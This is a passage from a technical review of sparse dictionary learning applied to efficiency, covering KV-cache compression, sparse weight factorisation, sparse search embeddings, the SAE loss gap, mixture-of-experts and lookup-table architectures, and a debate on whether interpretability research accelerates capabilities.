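Kim, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Lexico*, store each key and value as a sparse combination of entries from a dictionary of 4,096. Each layer has one dictionary for keys and one for values. The team trained them once per model on Wikipedia text and reused them for every task. A procedure called orthogonal matching pursuit encodes a vector $x$ with $s$ entries:

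1. Set the remaining error $r$ to $x$.
2. Find the entry $d_j$ with the largest $|d_j \cdot r|$ and add it to the selection.
3. Refit the coefficients of all selected entries by least squares, which brings their sum as close to $x$ as these entries allow.
4. Set $r$ to the new error and return to step 2 until the selection has $s$ entries.

An SAE's encoder scores all latents once. Matching pursuit rescores them after every choice, so it is less likely to pick two that cover the same part of $x$. In a test with 1,024 dictionary entries, 32 of them active, the norm of the error was 17% of the original vector's norm with Lexico, 20% with a TopK SAE and 27% with random dictionaries.

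The random dictionaries do so well because they use 32 active entries for a vector of 128 numbers, a quarter of its dimension. By comparison, 100 active latents on the residual stream of Gemma 2 9B would be under 3% of the dimension. Lexico's small errors are therefore not evidence that a much sparser dictionary could describe a whole layer equally well.

#### Bytes and accuracy

An uncompressed vector takes 256 bytes. In the compressed version, each coefficient takes 1 byte, its position in the dictionary takes 2, and another 2 bytes mark where the vector's code begins:

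$$3s + 2 \text{ bytes}$$

With $s = 16$ this is 50 bytes, or 19.5% of the original. The whole cache shrinks a little less, because Lexico keeps the latest 128 tokens uncompressed.

Kim and colleagues compared Lexico with KIVI, a quantisation method that stores each number in 4 or 2 bits instead of 16. The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B on LongBench (tasks with long inputs) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems). Percentages are cache sizes relative to the full cache.

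| Test | Full cache | KIVI | Lexico |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongBench | 50.3 | 49.8 (33.2%, 4 bits) | 50.0 (30.6%, $s=24$) |
| LongBench | 50.3 | 48.0 (21.1%, 2 bits) | 48.7 (21.4%, $s=16$) |
| LongBench | 50.3 | | 44.7 (12.4%, $s=8$) |
| GSM8K | 79.6 | 78.2 (38.2%, 4 bits) | 76.9 (36.9%, $s=24$) |
| GSM8K | 79.6 | 67.9 (25.7%, 2 bits) | 75.1 (26.1%, $s=14$) |
| GSM8K | 79.6 | | 51.7 (15.8%, $s=4$) |

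Lexico and KIVI perform almost equally well at about a third of the original size. Lexico's clearest advantage is on GSM8K at a quarter of the size, where it loses 4.5 points, compared with 11.7 for KIVI. It can also compress further than 2-bit quantisation allows, though at 15.8% of the original size it loses over a third of its GSM8K score.

The sizes don't include the dictionaries, which take about 67 MB for this model, as much as the full cache for 512 tokens. All users of the model can share the same dictionaries.

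Fairly large errors in the cache can lower the model's scores only modestly. In one experiment, the encoder added entries until the error was at most 30% as long as the vector or it had used 32 entries. The LongBench average fell from 50.3 to 48.9. When the error limit was 50%, or a quarter of the squared length, the average fell to 44.3.

Recent tokens are more sensitive to compression. On Qasper, a LongBench task with questions about scientific papers, Kim and colleagues fixed the cache at 25% of its original size and varied how much of it held uncompressed tokens. The score was 17.8 with 278 uncompressed tokens and 8.3 with none, even though the version with none had room for more entries per vector.

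Kim and colleagues cite compressed sensing and classical dictionary learning, both from signal processing, as the inspiration for Lexico's method. They include SAEs only as a baseline.

### The time cost of a compressed cache

A compressed cache can in principle also reduce computation. If a key is $Dy$, where $D$ is the dictionary and $y$ the sparse code, its product with a query $q$ is

$$q \cdot (Dy) = (qD) \cdot y$$

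The model can compute $qD$ once per query, and each earlier token then takes $s$ multiplications instead of 128. With 4,096 entries and $s = 24$, this method needs fewer multiplications than ordinary attention once the text is longer than about 5,000 tokens.

Lexico slows generation. On inputs of 1,000 tokens, Kim and colleagues measured 56 milliseconds per token for the forward pass, compared with 48 for the original model. Encoding the new keys and values took another 41 milliseconds, though this step can run in parallel.

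*FAD-KV* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) independently tests Lexico on two Llama models and Qwen3-4B. It also times a version of Lexico that adds entries to the dictionary when the existing ones reconstruct a vector badly. On Llama 3.1 8B, this version took 75.6 milliseconds per token, compared with 30.2 for the uncompressed cache.

Their own method cuts this to 51.8 milliseconds by preselecting the entries that best match a vector and searching only those. In a test with Llama 3.2 3B, the 256 best matches out of 4,096 contained 86% of the entries that the full search would choose. The method also keeps the dictionary at a fixed size by overwriting entries that no vector in the current cache uses.

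Compression still slows generation for a single user, but it can increase total throughput when memory limits how many texts a chip can process at once. With 24 GB of memory and texts of about 16,000 tokens, the smaller Llama model produced a total of 141 tokens per second with the compressed cache and 71 with the uncompressed one.

The new tests also weaken the claim that one fixed dictionary suits every task. With Llama 3.1 8B, the fixed dictionary did nearly as well as a growing one on most tests. But with Qwen3-4B, it scored 14% against the growing dictionary's 26% on a long-text reasoning test, and 70.9% against 78.4% on a set of retrieval tasks. The dictionary learned from Wikipedia probably fits some of Qwen's keys and values poorly. Zhu and colleagues' main accuracy tables have no results for the full cache, so they don't show how much accuracy compression loses in total.

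#### A cache dictionary built from SAE code

In *LLM Inference in a Flash!*, Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2026) built on the open-source SAE code by Gao and colleagues. They found that training an encoder and decoder together could be unstable when few entries were active, so they kept only the decoder and instead encoded vectors with a simpler matching pursuit that skips the refitting step.

Each dictionary has 32,768 entries. To read the cache, the model first scores all earlier tokens using only 3 entries per key, then uses 16 entries for the highest-scoring tenth. This cuts the cache data read per token by a factor of 15, not counting the dictionary.

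Combined with 8-bit weights and activations, the method lowered the average score on five LongBench tasks from 44.1 to 43.7 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 44.4 to 44.2 for Qwen 2.5 7B. Qwen's score on code completion fell much further, from 66.7 to 59.5, but higher scores on question answering offset most of that loss in the average.

Leaving out the dictionary matters on ordinary hardware, which has to read it from memory for every token. Zhao and colleagues calculated the effect for a standard processor with Llama 3.1 8B:

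| Text length | Uncompressed cache | Compressed cache |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens | 183.7 ms per token | 190.4 ms per token |
| 256,000 tokens | 631.5 ms per token | 217.4 ms per token |

They designed the method for flash memory that can compute where the data is stored, so the dictionary never has to move. They project that such a device would take 143.5 milliseconds per token on the longer text. All of these times come from a model of the hardware, since they did not build the device.

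### Factorising the weights

Weights stay the same for every input, so the slow search for a sparse code has to run only once. Makhov, Shopkhoev and colleagues (2025), in *CoSpaDi*, approximate a weight matrix $W$ with $d_1$ rows and $d_2$ columns as

$$W \approx DS$$

where $D$ is a dictionary with $k$ columns and each column of $S$ has only $s$ nonzero numbers. The usual alternative is a low-rank approximation, in which every column of $W$ is a combination of the same $r$ directions. CoSpaDi lets each column choose its own directions.

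To shrink a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix by 20%, a low-rank approximation, which stores $r(d_1 + d_2)$ numbers, can use a rank of $r = 1{,}638$. CoSpaDi stores $d_1 k + s d_2$ numbers and sets $k = 2s$, so it can use a dictionary of $k = 2{,}184$ directions, with $s = 1{,}092$ nonzero coefficients per column. Each column thus uses fewer directions than in the low-rank version but can select them from a larger set. The positions of the nonzero entries in the coefficient matrix $S$ also have to be stored, and Makhov and colleagues make room for them by shortening each coefficient from 16 bits to 14.

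Unlike an SAE's dictionary, this one has fewer entries than the vectors have dimensions, and each column uses half of the entries. If the model stores features in superposition, the dictionary has too few entries to give each feature its own.

#### Preserving outputs instead of weights

CoSpaDi minimises the error in the layer's outputs on sample text, not the error in the weights. If the rows of $X$ are the layer's inputs, the target is

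$$\|XW - X\tilde{W}\|^2 = \|L(W - \tilde{W})\|^2, \qquad L^{\top}L = X^{\top}X$$

where $\tilde{W}$ is the compressed matrix. Multiplying $W$ by $L$ therefore turns the task into ordinary dictionary learning. Training alternates between matching pursuit, which finds $S$, and an update of the dictionary.

Using sample text affects accuracy more than the choice of factorisation does. On Llama 3.2 1B at 20% compression, both methods failed without sample text, averaging 24.5% accuracy for the dictionary and 23.9% for low rank, compared with 57.6% for the original model. With sample text, they averaged 42.7% and 37.6%.

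#### Accuracy at equal size

Makhov and colleagues compared CoSpaDi with SVD-LLM, a low-rank method that also uses sample text. The table gives average accuracy on eight benchmarks, with perplexity on Wikipedia text in brackets. Perplexity is the exponential of the cross-entropy, and lower is better.

| Model | Size reduction | SVD-LLM | CoSpaDi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, original 70.4% (7.3) | 20% | 54.1% (41) | 61.8% (20) |
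| | 30% | 43.6% (150) | 53.7% (45) |
| | 40% | 32.0% (550) | 40.7% (180) |
| Qwen3-8B, original 70.5% (12) | 20% | 62.5% (21) | 65.7% (18) |
| | 30% | 55.8% (27) | 60.0% (23) |
| | 40% | 45.4% (43) | 50.3% (36) |

CoSpaDi does better in every row but still damages the model severely. On Llama 3 8B, cutting the weights' storage by 20% raises the loss by $\ln(20/7.3) \approx 1.0$ nats, which is more than most of the increases from splicing in a single SAE. The increase per token may be somewhat smaller, because evaluation software often averages this perplexity over words.

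Quantisation saves more memory and adds far less loss. When Zhao and colleagues stored the weights and activations of Llama 3.1 8B in 8 bits instead of 16, perplexity on a similar test rose from 7.545 to 7.551, which means the loss rose by less than 0.001 nats. CoSpaDi's advantage over low-rank methods therefore doesn't make it the best way to halve a model's size, though developers can combine a factorisation with quantisation.

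Whether CoSpaDi does better than pruning, which removes parts of the network, depends on the benchmark. At about the same size, the pruning method ReplaceMe had a lower average score than CoSpaDi (58.0% versus 61.8%) but scored much higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge (51.7% versus 42.8%).

Several layers can also share one dictionary, as in Ghilardi and colleagues' experiments with SAEs. On Llama 2 7B at 20% compression, sharing raised CoSpaDi's average accuracy from 57.3% to 59.3%, compared with 65.1% for the uncompressed model.

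#### Speed and later methods

Compressing the 1-billion-parameter Llama model with CoSpaDi took almost 11 hours on one A100 chip. The compressed model runs slightly faster than the original if only suitable layers are compressed. In one test on Llama 3 8B, Makhov and colleagues shrank two of the three matrices in each MLP by 40%. CoSpaDi raised the speed from 44 tokens per second to 48 and kept an average accuracy of 61.9%. Low-rank compression reached 53 tokens per second, but its average accuracy was 53.5%.

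The dictionary updates come from K-SVD, an algorithm published in 2006 for signal processing, and the authors don't try to interpret the entries. Methods from 2026 mostly try to avoid its long training:

- *COMPOT* (2026) requires the dictionary's entries to be perpendicular to each other, which gives exact formulas for both training steps.
- *ROCKET* (2026) performs what amounts to a single round of dictionary learning and chooses a different degree of compression for each layer.
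- *GeoPair* (2026) shares dictionaries between layers. Of the changes tested, switching from dense to sparse coefficients improved accuracy the most, which supports CoSpaDi's main idea.

### Sparse codes for search

Search systems can find similar texts or images by comparing their embeddings. Long embeddings are accurate but slow to compare. Matryoshka embeddings are trained so that the first 64 or 256 numbers, for example, can also be used alone as a shorter embedding.

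Wen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Matryoshka*, instead leave the embedding model unchanged and train an SAE on its output. Their method, Contrastive Sparse Representation (CSR), draws directly on interpretability research. It uses the TopK design and auxiliary loss by Gao and colleagues and adds a contrastive loss for a batch of $B$ items with sparse codes $z_i$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{contrast}} = -\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} \ln \frac{e^{z_i \cdot z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{B} e^{z_i \cdot z_j}}$$

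This loss is low when different items have few active latents in common. Training with it makes items easier to tell apart and reduces the number of dead latents. The search system compares the sparse codes directly and does not need the reconstruction.

Wen and colleagues applied CSR to NV-Embed-V2, a text model whose embeddings each contain 4,096 numbers. The table shows their results averaged over three datasets per task, and includes the best Matryoshka embedding of each length. Search times are relative to CSR's.

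| Embedding | Active numbers | Search time | Classification | Clustering | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NV-Embed-V2, full | 4,096 | 37.6 | 88.5 | 56.0 | 61.5 |
| Stella, Matryoshka | 256 | 2.6 | 84.4 | 52.4 | 56.7 |
| Jina-V3, Matryoshka | 64 | 1.2 | 69.1 | 40.2 | 48.9 |
| NV-Embed-V2, plain SAE | 32 | 1.0 | 83.6 | 52.8 | 50.1 |
| NV-Embed-V2, CSR | 32 | 1.0 | 86.5 | 55.2 | 55.6 |

With 32 active latents, CSR loses 2 points on classification and under 1 on clustering, but 6 on retrieval. Search is about 38 times faster than with the full embedding. Wen and colleagues claim a 61-fold speedup in their text, which doesn't match their table.

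The comparison with Matryoshka embeddings favours CSR because the embeddings come from different models and because CSR was trained on other examples from each test dataset, while the Matryoshka models were used as released.

Matching images with captions is a fairer test because both methods start from the same model. The figures are the percentage of searches on the MS COCO dataset that return a correct result in the top five.

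| Active numbers | Matryoshka, image to text | CSR, image to text | Matryoshka, text to image | CSR, text to image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 67.1 | 71.4 | 77.5 | 83.5 |
| 128 | 64.2 | 69.3 | 73.0 | 81.0 |
| 64 | 62.6 | 62.8 | 72.4 | 78.1 |

The full embedding, with 512 numbers, scores 74.4 and 86.5. CSR scores higher than the Matryoshka version in every row, even though it trains only 1.1 million weights and the Matryoshka version retrains all 86 million. But a sparse code also has to store the position of each active latent. If a position takes as much space as a value, 64 active latents need the same memory as 128 ordinary numbers. At that size, CSR scores slightly lower from image to text (62.8 versus 64.2) and higher from text to image (78.1 versus 73.0). 256 active latents would also take as much memory as the full embedding.

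Wen and colleagues attribute the narrower lead at high sparsity to dead latents, which the contrastive loss reduced but did not eliminate. *CSRv2* (2026) reports cutting the share of dead latents from 80% to 20%, partly by starting training with many active latents and gradually lowering the number. With only 2 active latents, accuracy rose by 14%, matching the original CSR with 8 active latents and a Matryoshka embedding with 32 numbers. However, CSRv2 also retrains the whole embedding model, so it loses one of CSR's main advantages, which was needing little training.

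## Whether the loss gap rules out more efficient architectures

Sparse dictionaries can save memory and search time, but a language model that needed far fewer operations would be a bigger gain. The loss gaps of SAEs seem to rule this out, by an argument in four steps:

1. Replacing a model's activations with an SAE's reconstructions adds a lot of loss.
2. This loss comes from dictionary learning itself, so better training can't remove it.
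3. Any efficient model based on dictionary learning would have to compute with such reconstructions.
4. Dictionary learning therefore can't make models more efficient.

The loss gap doesn't rule out more efficient architectures, mainly because the sparse models that do save computation don't use reconstructions. The claims about the size and cause of the loss are also weaker than they look.

### When a loss gap is too large

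Whether a loss gap is too large depends on how much computation it saves. Suppose that a replacement for a model needs only a share $s$ of the original's operations per token. A smaller dense model with a share $s$ of the parameters would be about as cheap to run. Developers often scale parameters and training text in equal proportion, so training the smaller model would take about $s^2$ of the original's compute. The replacement is the better of the two only if its compute-equivalent $f$ satisfies

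$$f > s^2$$

For GPT-4's SAE, $f$ is 10%, so a replacement with the same loss would still be worth having if it used less than $\sqrt{0.1} \approx 32\%$ of GPT-4's operations. The spliced GPT-4 uses more operations than the original, so it would miss this threshold even with a smaller loss gap. The rule also understates the replacement's total compute, because it leaves out training the original model and the dictionary.

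The cause of the loss is only partly known. On open models, researchers closed 20 to 55% of the gap by training SAEs on the model's output or adapting the model to the SAEs, so at least some of the loss comes from how people train and use SAEs. In two of six Gemma 2 layers, part of the error stayed about the same size at every SAE width, which suggests a limit for dictionaries with a fixed number of active latents.

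Neither finding would matter much for a design that doesn't use the reconstructions. In their SAE paper, Gao and colleagues treat the latents, rather than the reconstructions, as the important product of training.

### What a spliced SAE costs to run

Even a perfect SAE would save nothing when spliced into a model. Take an SAE with 131,072 latents on the residual stream of Gemma 2 9B. Google DeepMind's technical report, *Gemma 2* (2024), gives the sizes needed to compare its encoder with a layer of the model. At two operations per weight, the counts per token are

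$$\text{encoder:} \quad 2 \times 131{,}072 \times 3{,}584 \approx 0.94 \times 10^{9}$$

$$\text{one layer:} \quad 2 \times \frac{8{,}324{,}201{,}984}{42} \approx 0.40 \times 10^{9}$$

The long number is the model's parameter count without embeddings, and adding up the matrices confirms it. Each layer has 154.1 million weights in its MLP and 44.0 million in attention. Over 42 layers, these account for all but 0.6 million of the total, and normalisation factors make up the rest. Comparing a token with all earlier ones adds at most 0.13 billion operations per layer at the model's full context of 8,192 tokens, so the encoder still needs far more operations than the layer.

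The table gives the same count for the other common widths in Gemma Scope. The whole model, including its output matrix, takes about 18.5 billion operations per token.

| Latents | Encoder operations per token | Relative to one layer | Relative to the whole model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 0.12 billion | 0.3 times | 0.6% |
| 131,072 | 0.94 billion | 2.4 times | 5.1% |
| 1,048,576 | 7.5 billion | 19 times | 41% |

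The decoder adds less than a million operations if it processes only the 100 active latents. Running SAEs with 131,072 latents at all 42 layers alongside the model would roughly triple the total computation.

#### Narrow transcoders

A transcoder can save operations because it replaces an MLP, but only if it is narrow. Gemma's MLP has three matrices of 3,584 by 14,336 weights, while a transcoder's encoder has 3,584 weights per latent. The two need the same number of operations at

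$$3 \times 14{,}336 = 43{,}008 \text{ latents}$$

Transcoders with 16,384 latents in every layer would cut the whole model's operations by about 43%. That gives $s = 0.57$ and $s^2 = 0.32$, so the compute-equivalent would have to stay above 32%. With the exponent of 0.05 used for GPT-4, the reducible loss could rise by at most 5.9%, or about 0.06 nats if the reducible loss is 1 nat.

This allows an average of 0.0014 nats for each of the 42 layers. A single SAE on an MLP output of Gemma-7B added 0.022 nats, although it used only 11 active latents and more would have reduced the gap. The loss is a serious obstacle here, and training a smaller dense model would very probably give a better result than fitting narrow transcoders to a trained model. Wider transcoders might add less loss, but past 43,008 latents they need more operations than the MLPs. The cross-layer transcoder estimated for Gemma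 2 9B also needs more operations than the MLPs.

### Why sparse features don't automatically save work

If a trained network is simulating a larger, sparser one, running the larger network directly would require much wider layers, because each feature taken out of superposition gets its own unit. The added width could offset the compute saved by having most units inactive on any token.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a matrix of 3,584 by 3,584 weights connects two layers that each represent 131,072 features. The unpacked version has 131,072 inputs and outputs, or 17 billion possible connections, over 1,300 times as many as the original has weights. If 100 features are active, the number of multiplications depends on how many connections each feature has:

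- The original matrix takes 12.8 million multiplications.
- If each active feature connects to all 131,072 outputs, the unpacked version takes 13.1 million.
- If each active feature connects to only 100 outputs, it takes 10,000.

Sparse activations alone don't reduce the computation in this example, but combining them with sparse connections cuts it by a factor of more than 1,000. Nobody knows how many connections the features of a real model need, so the reduction there could be much smaller.

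The saving also depends on finding the active features with little compute, whereas an SAE's encoder scores every latent on every token. In an efficient unpacked network, the active features would activate the next ones directly, without returning to a dense residual stream. The hardware would also have to fetch 10,000 scattered weights almost as efficiently as it processes a contiguous block of them, and current chips are very bad at this.

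### Training a model with sparse weights

An SAE decomposes a model already trained with dense weights, but researchers can instead train a sparse model from the start. Such a model has no loss gap from splicing, because it computes with its own activations rather than reconstructions of them. Any harm from sparsity appears directly in its loss on text.

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained small transformers with mostly zero weights on Python code. After every training update, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They gradually lowered the share of nonzero weights over the first half of training, down to about 1 in 1,000 for the sparsest models. They also kept only a quarter of the activations in most parts of the network.

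The aim was to make models easier to understand. For 20 simple coding tasks, Gao and colleagues searched for the smallest part of the model that could do the task. These parts were about 16 times smaller in sparse models than in dense models with the same loss on ordinary code. One part, which closes a string with the right kind of quotation mark, has only 12 nodes and 9 connections. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial share of the nonzero weights in such models can be understood individually, unlike the weights of dense models.

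#### The compute penalty

The sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as dense models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues had not managed to scale them beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping them interpretable, and they think such models are unlikely ever to reach frontier capabilities.

Much of the penalty comes from hardware. Nvidia's H100 chip performs about 989 trillion operations per second on its Tensor Cores, which multiply solid blocks of numbers, and about 60 trillion on its other units. Scattered nonzero weights don't form solid blocks, so the Tensor Cores spend most of their time multiplying by zero. Skipping the zeros means using the slower units, which Gao and colleagues found better only when fewer than 1% of the weights were nonzero. The chip also supports a regular pattern with two zeros in every four weights, but this at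 most doubles the speed.

A rough calculation shows how much multiplying by zero could matter. If 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero and the chip processes all of them, only 1 multiplication in 1,000 is useful. A sparse model with a penalty of 1,000 would then need as many useful multiplications as the dense model, and one with a penalty of 100 would need a tenth as many. If units that are 16 times slower ran only the useful multiplications, the sparse model would take 16 times as long as the dense one in the first case and 1.6 times as long in the second. This is close to a best case, because it assumes that the slower units handle scattered weights without further delay.

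Training adds further inefficiencies. The gradient for a weight matrix is the product of two dense matrices, even if most of the weights are zero, and the optimiser keeps running averages for every weight. The model also has many more nonzero weights during the first half of training than at the end. Gao and colleagues think these problems can be solved, but they don't expect sparse models ever to match dense ones in hardware efficiency. Even a specialised chip would need extra space for wires that can carry any weight to any arithmetic unit.

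#### Connecting a sparse model to a dense one

Gao and colleagues also trained sparse models to match the computation of an existing dense model. Before each attention and MLP sublayer, an encoder maps the dense model's activations to the sparse model's, and a decoder maps them back. Each encoder-decoder pair is in effect an SAE whose latents are the sparse model's activations.

In a preliminary test, researchers changed a sparse-model channel that represents the type of quotation mark, then translated the change into the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. The method is a way to explain the dense model, and it saves no computation because both models have to run.

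### Designs that gain from sparse activation

Mixture-of-experts models avoid both the compute-heavy search and the scattered weights. Each layer has many separate MLPs, called experts, and a small router that scores them and runs only the few with the highest scores. The weights inside an expert are dense, so Tensor Cores can process them efficiently. The router needs little compute because it chooses among dozens of large experts instead of 100,000 latents.

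In *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026), from DeepSeek and Peking University, compared such a model with a dense one and with their own design, Engram. They trained all four models in the table on the same 262 billion tokens. Each model uses 3.8 billion parameters per token, excluding token embeddings. The last five rows give percentage accuracy on tests of general knowledge (MMLU), difficult reasoning (BBH), trivia, mathematics (GSM8K) and programming (HumanEval).

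| | Dense | Mixture of experts | With Engram | With larger Engram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 4.1 billion | 26.7 billion | 26.7 billion | 39.5 billion |
| Of these, in Engram tables | 0 | 0 | 5.7 billion | 18.5 billion |
| Validation loss | 1.768 | 1.634 | 1.622 | 1.610 |
| MMLU | 48.6 | 57.4 | 60.4 | 60.6 |
| BBH | 42.8 | 50.9 | 55.9 | 57.5 |
| TriviaQA | 33.0 | 48.8 | 50.7 | 51.8 |
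| GSM8K | 35.5 | 58.4 | 60.6 | 62.6 |
| HumanEval | 26.8 | 37.8 | 40.8 | 38.4 |

The mixture-of-experts model has a loss 0.134 nats lower than the dense model's for about the same computation per token. In many of the open models, splicing in a single SAE raised the loss by a similar amount, though the models and texts differ. For each token, the mixture-of-experts model runs 2 experts that are always active and 6 chosen from another 72. Scoring those 72 to choose the 6 takes about 0.4 million operations per layer with a residual stream of 2,560 dimensions, compared with 940 million for the SAE encoder on Gemma 2 9B.

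Sparse activation can therefore make models much more efficient, and Cheng and colleagues call mixture-of-experts the de facto standard for frontier models. But an expert is a large block of weights, so these results don't show that a network built from individual interpretable features would also be efficient.

#### A million small experts

Memory layers use much smaller units. They store many vectors, each with a key, and fetch the few whose keys best match the current activation. PEER, which X. O. He introduced in 2024 as a mixture of a million experts, applies the same kind of search to single-neuron experts. These units are about as small as an SAE's latents.

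PEER can afford a million experts because it uses product keys, a method from 2019. Each key consists of two halves, and each half comes from a list of 1,024, which gives $1{,}024^2 \approx 1.05$ million combinations. The search works as follows:

1. Split the query vector into two halves.
2. Compare each half with its own list of 1,024 half-keys and keep the best matches.
3. Combine the best matches from both lists and keep the pairs with the highest total score.

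For $N$ keys of $n$ dimensions, comparing the halves takes $n\sqrt{N}$ multiplications instead of $nN$. With about a million keys and 3,584 dimensions, that is 3.7 million instead of 3.8 billion. But the keys share their halves, so they can't point in arbitrary directions as an SAE's encoder weights can. An SAE with this kind of encoder would take little compute to run, but its reconstructions might be worse.

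Cheng and colleagues describe PEER and similar memory layers as adding a lot of capacity with a negligible effect on computation. This makes them the existing designs most similar to a network built from many small features, although they don't require their units to be interpretable.

#### Looking up phrases instead of computing them

Engram avoids the search altogether, because the text itself determines which entries to fetch:

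1. Merge tokens that differ only in details such as capital letters.
2. Take the last two tokens and the last three tokens, and use a fixed formula to turn each sequence into positions in large tables.
3. Fetch the learned vectors at those positions.
4. Compare the vectors with the current residual stream and scale them down if they don't fit the context. This also limits the harm when unrelated phrases share a position.
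5. Mix the result slightly with those of neighbouring tokens and add it to the residual stream.

The smaller Engram model has as many parameters as the mixture of experts, because Cheng and colleagues removed 17 of the 72 selectable experts to make room for the tables. It reached the mixture of experts' final training loss after 46,000 of 50,000 steps, so the tables saved about 8% of the training compute. This gain is modest compared with the gain from replacing a dense model with a mixture of experts.

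Putting too many parameters in the memory tables makes the model worse. In a separate experiment with 9.9-billion-parameter models, the loss was 1.7248 without tables and 1.7109 with about 20% of the inactive parameters in tables. At about 60%, the model was no better than one without tables, and above that it was worse.

The design's strength is storage, because the positions depend only on the tokens and the system can therefore fetch the vectors from ordinary computer memory while the first layer is still running. A table with 100 billion parameters slowed a 4-billion-parameter model by 1.9% and an 8-billion-parameter model by 2.8%. *Pooling Engram Conditional Memory in Large Language Models using CXL* (2026) describes the tables as needing a lot of storage but little computation, which makes them well suited to memory shared by several machines.

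The tables can't store every kind of feature, because what they return depends only on the last few words. Understanding a longer passage still depends mainly on the rest of the network. When Cheng and colleagues switched off the tables in a trained model, it kept 81 to 93% of its scores on reading comprehension, but only 29 to 44% on tests of factual knowledge.

#### Whether these designs owe anything to SAEs

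Mixture-of-experts layers for language models date from 2017 and product keys from 2019, several years before researchers applied SAEs to large language models. PEER builds on both. Templeton and colleagues later suggested using a mixture of experts to reduce the compute needed to train SAEs, which would bring an idea from efficient architectures into interpretability.

Cheng and colleagues don't credit SAE research when they discuss earlier work, which includes word-sequence models, recommender systems, memory networks and studies of how transformers store facts. They do cite a 1997 paper by Olshausen and Field on sparse coding in the visual cortex, an early example of dictionary learning, but only to support the general point that sparsity is common in intelligent systems. Other interpretability research had more influence on Engram.

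### Whether interpretability research speeds up capabilities

Some researchers worry that interpretability will make AI systems more capable faster than it makes them safer. Hobbhahn and Chan (2023) address this worry in *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research*, arguing that a basic finding about how networks operate often suggests ways to improve them, even if its discoverers were interested only in safety. They don't recommend a general rule for or against publishing. They think the decision depends mainly on how much a piece of work helps make AI safe compared with how much it advances capabilities.

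One commenter on the post doubted that interpretability research is likely enough to increase capabilities to justify general caution. The commenter argued that researchers should withhold a result if they have a specific reason to think it dangerous, as in any other field. Another replied that anyone trying to build artificial general intelligence as fast as possible would do a good amount of interpretability research and want to hire the field's leading researchers.

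The debate also included the optimistic view that interpretability would encourage progress towards models that people can understand. The objection was that a system made from well-understood parts can still be incomprehensible as a whole. OpenAI's sparse models are also easier to understand but take at least 100 times the compute, so a developer who wanted capable models would be unlikely to choose that design.

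#### The case of H3

H3, a 2022 language-model design that replaces most attention layers with a mechanism that needs less compute, is a suspected example of a capability gain. Its developers tested candidate designs on small tasks related to induction heads, a type of attention head that interpretability researchers had described. The LessWrong post *Interpretability externalities case study* discusses H3. According to a comment there, apparently by Chan, concern about H3 was one reason for the post on publishing, and H3 shouldn't change anyone's mind much in either direction.

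The commenters also raised a more general doubt, known as the bitter lesson, that almost every attempt to build extra structure into neural networks eventually loses to simpler methods with more compute. They listed a few exceptions, such as attention, residual connections, layer normalisation and better ways of encoding word positions, none of which came from dictionary learning.

The public evidence favours those who doubt that SAEs will lead to more efficient architectures. The most successful sparse architectures did not come from work on SAEs, and the main savings from sparse dictionaries are in storage and search. This evidence is limited, though, because companies have little reason to publish how they make their models more efficient.

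#### Gains from insight

Interpretability research could still lead to better architectures indirectly, by revealing something about existing models that designers can use. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, a Stanford essay, argues that this has already happened, citing studies of unusually large activations and of attention sinks (tokens that attract a lot of attention regardless of their meaning). The essay credits this work with many fundamental improvements, but notes that the analyses were often informal and relied on intuition and trial and error.

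Engram is a more detailed example. To motivate the design, Cheng and colleagues used a result from Patchscopes, a method in which a language model describes an internal activation in words. As a model processed the phrase "Diana, Princess of Wales", the descriptions of the last token changed from layer to layer:

| Layers | What the description refers to |
|---|---|
| 1–2 | Wales, as a country in the United Kingdom |
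| 3 | a country in Europe |
| 4–5 | the title Princess of Wales, without a particular person |
| 6 | Diana, Princess of Wales |

Cheng and colleagues concluded that models use several early layers to assemble names that they could look up instead. A one-sentence description of an activation was enough to support this idea, even though it leaves out far more of the activation than an SAE's reconstruction does. The idea also drew on earlier work in which other researchers added tables of word sequences to language models.

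They also used interpretability methods on the finished model. They converted each layer's activations directly into predictions, and those from Engram's early layers were closer to the final prediction than those from the early layers of the ordinary mixture of experts. Engram's activations at layer 5 were most similar to those at about layer 12 of the other model. Both results fit the explanation that the tables save early layers some work.

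An inaccurate dictionary could still suggest ideas for more efficient architectures. For instance, the row of seven Copenhagen latents in Anthropic's per-layer transcoders could lead a designer to try a network that stores a piece of information once and lets later layers reuse it. The designer would test the network's efficiency by training it and comparing its loss with that of an ordinary model at equal compute, and the transcoders' loss gap would not affect the result.
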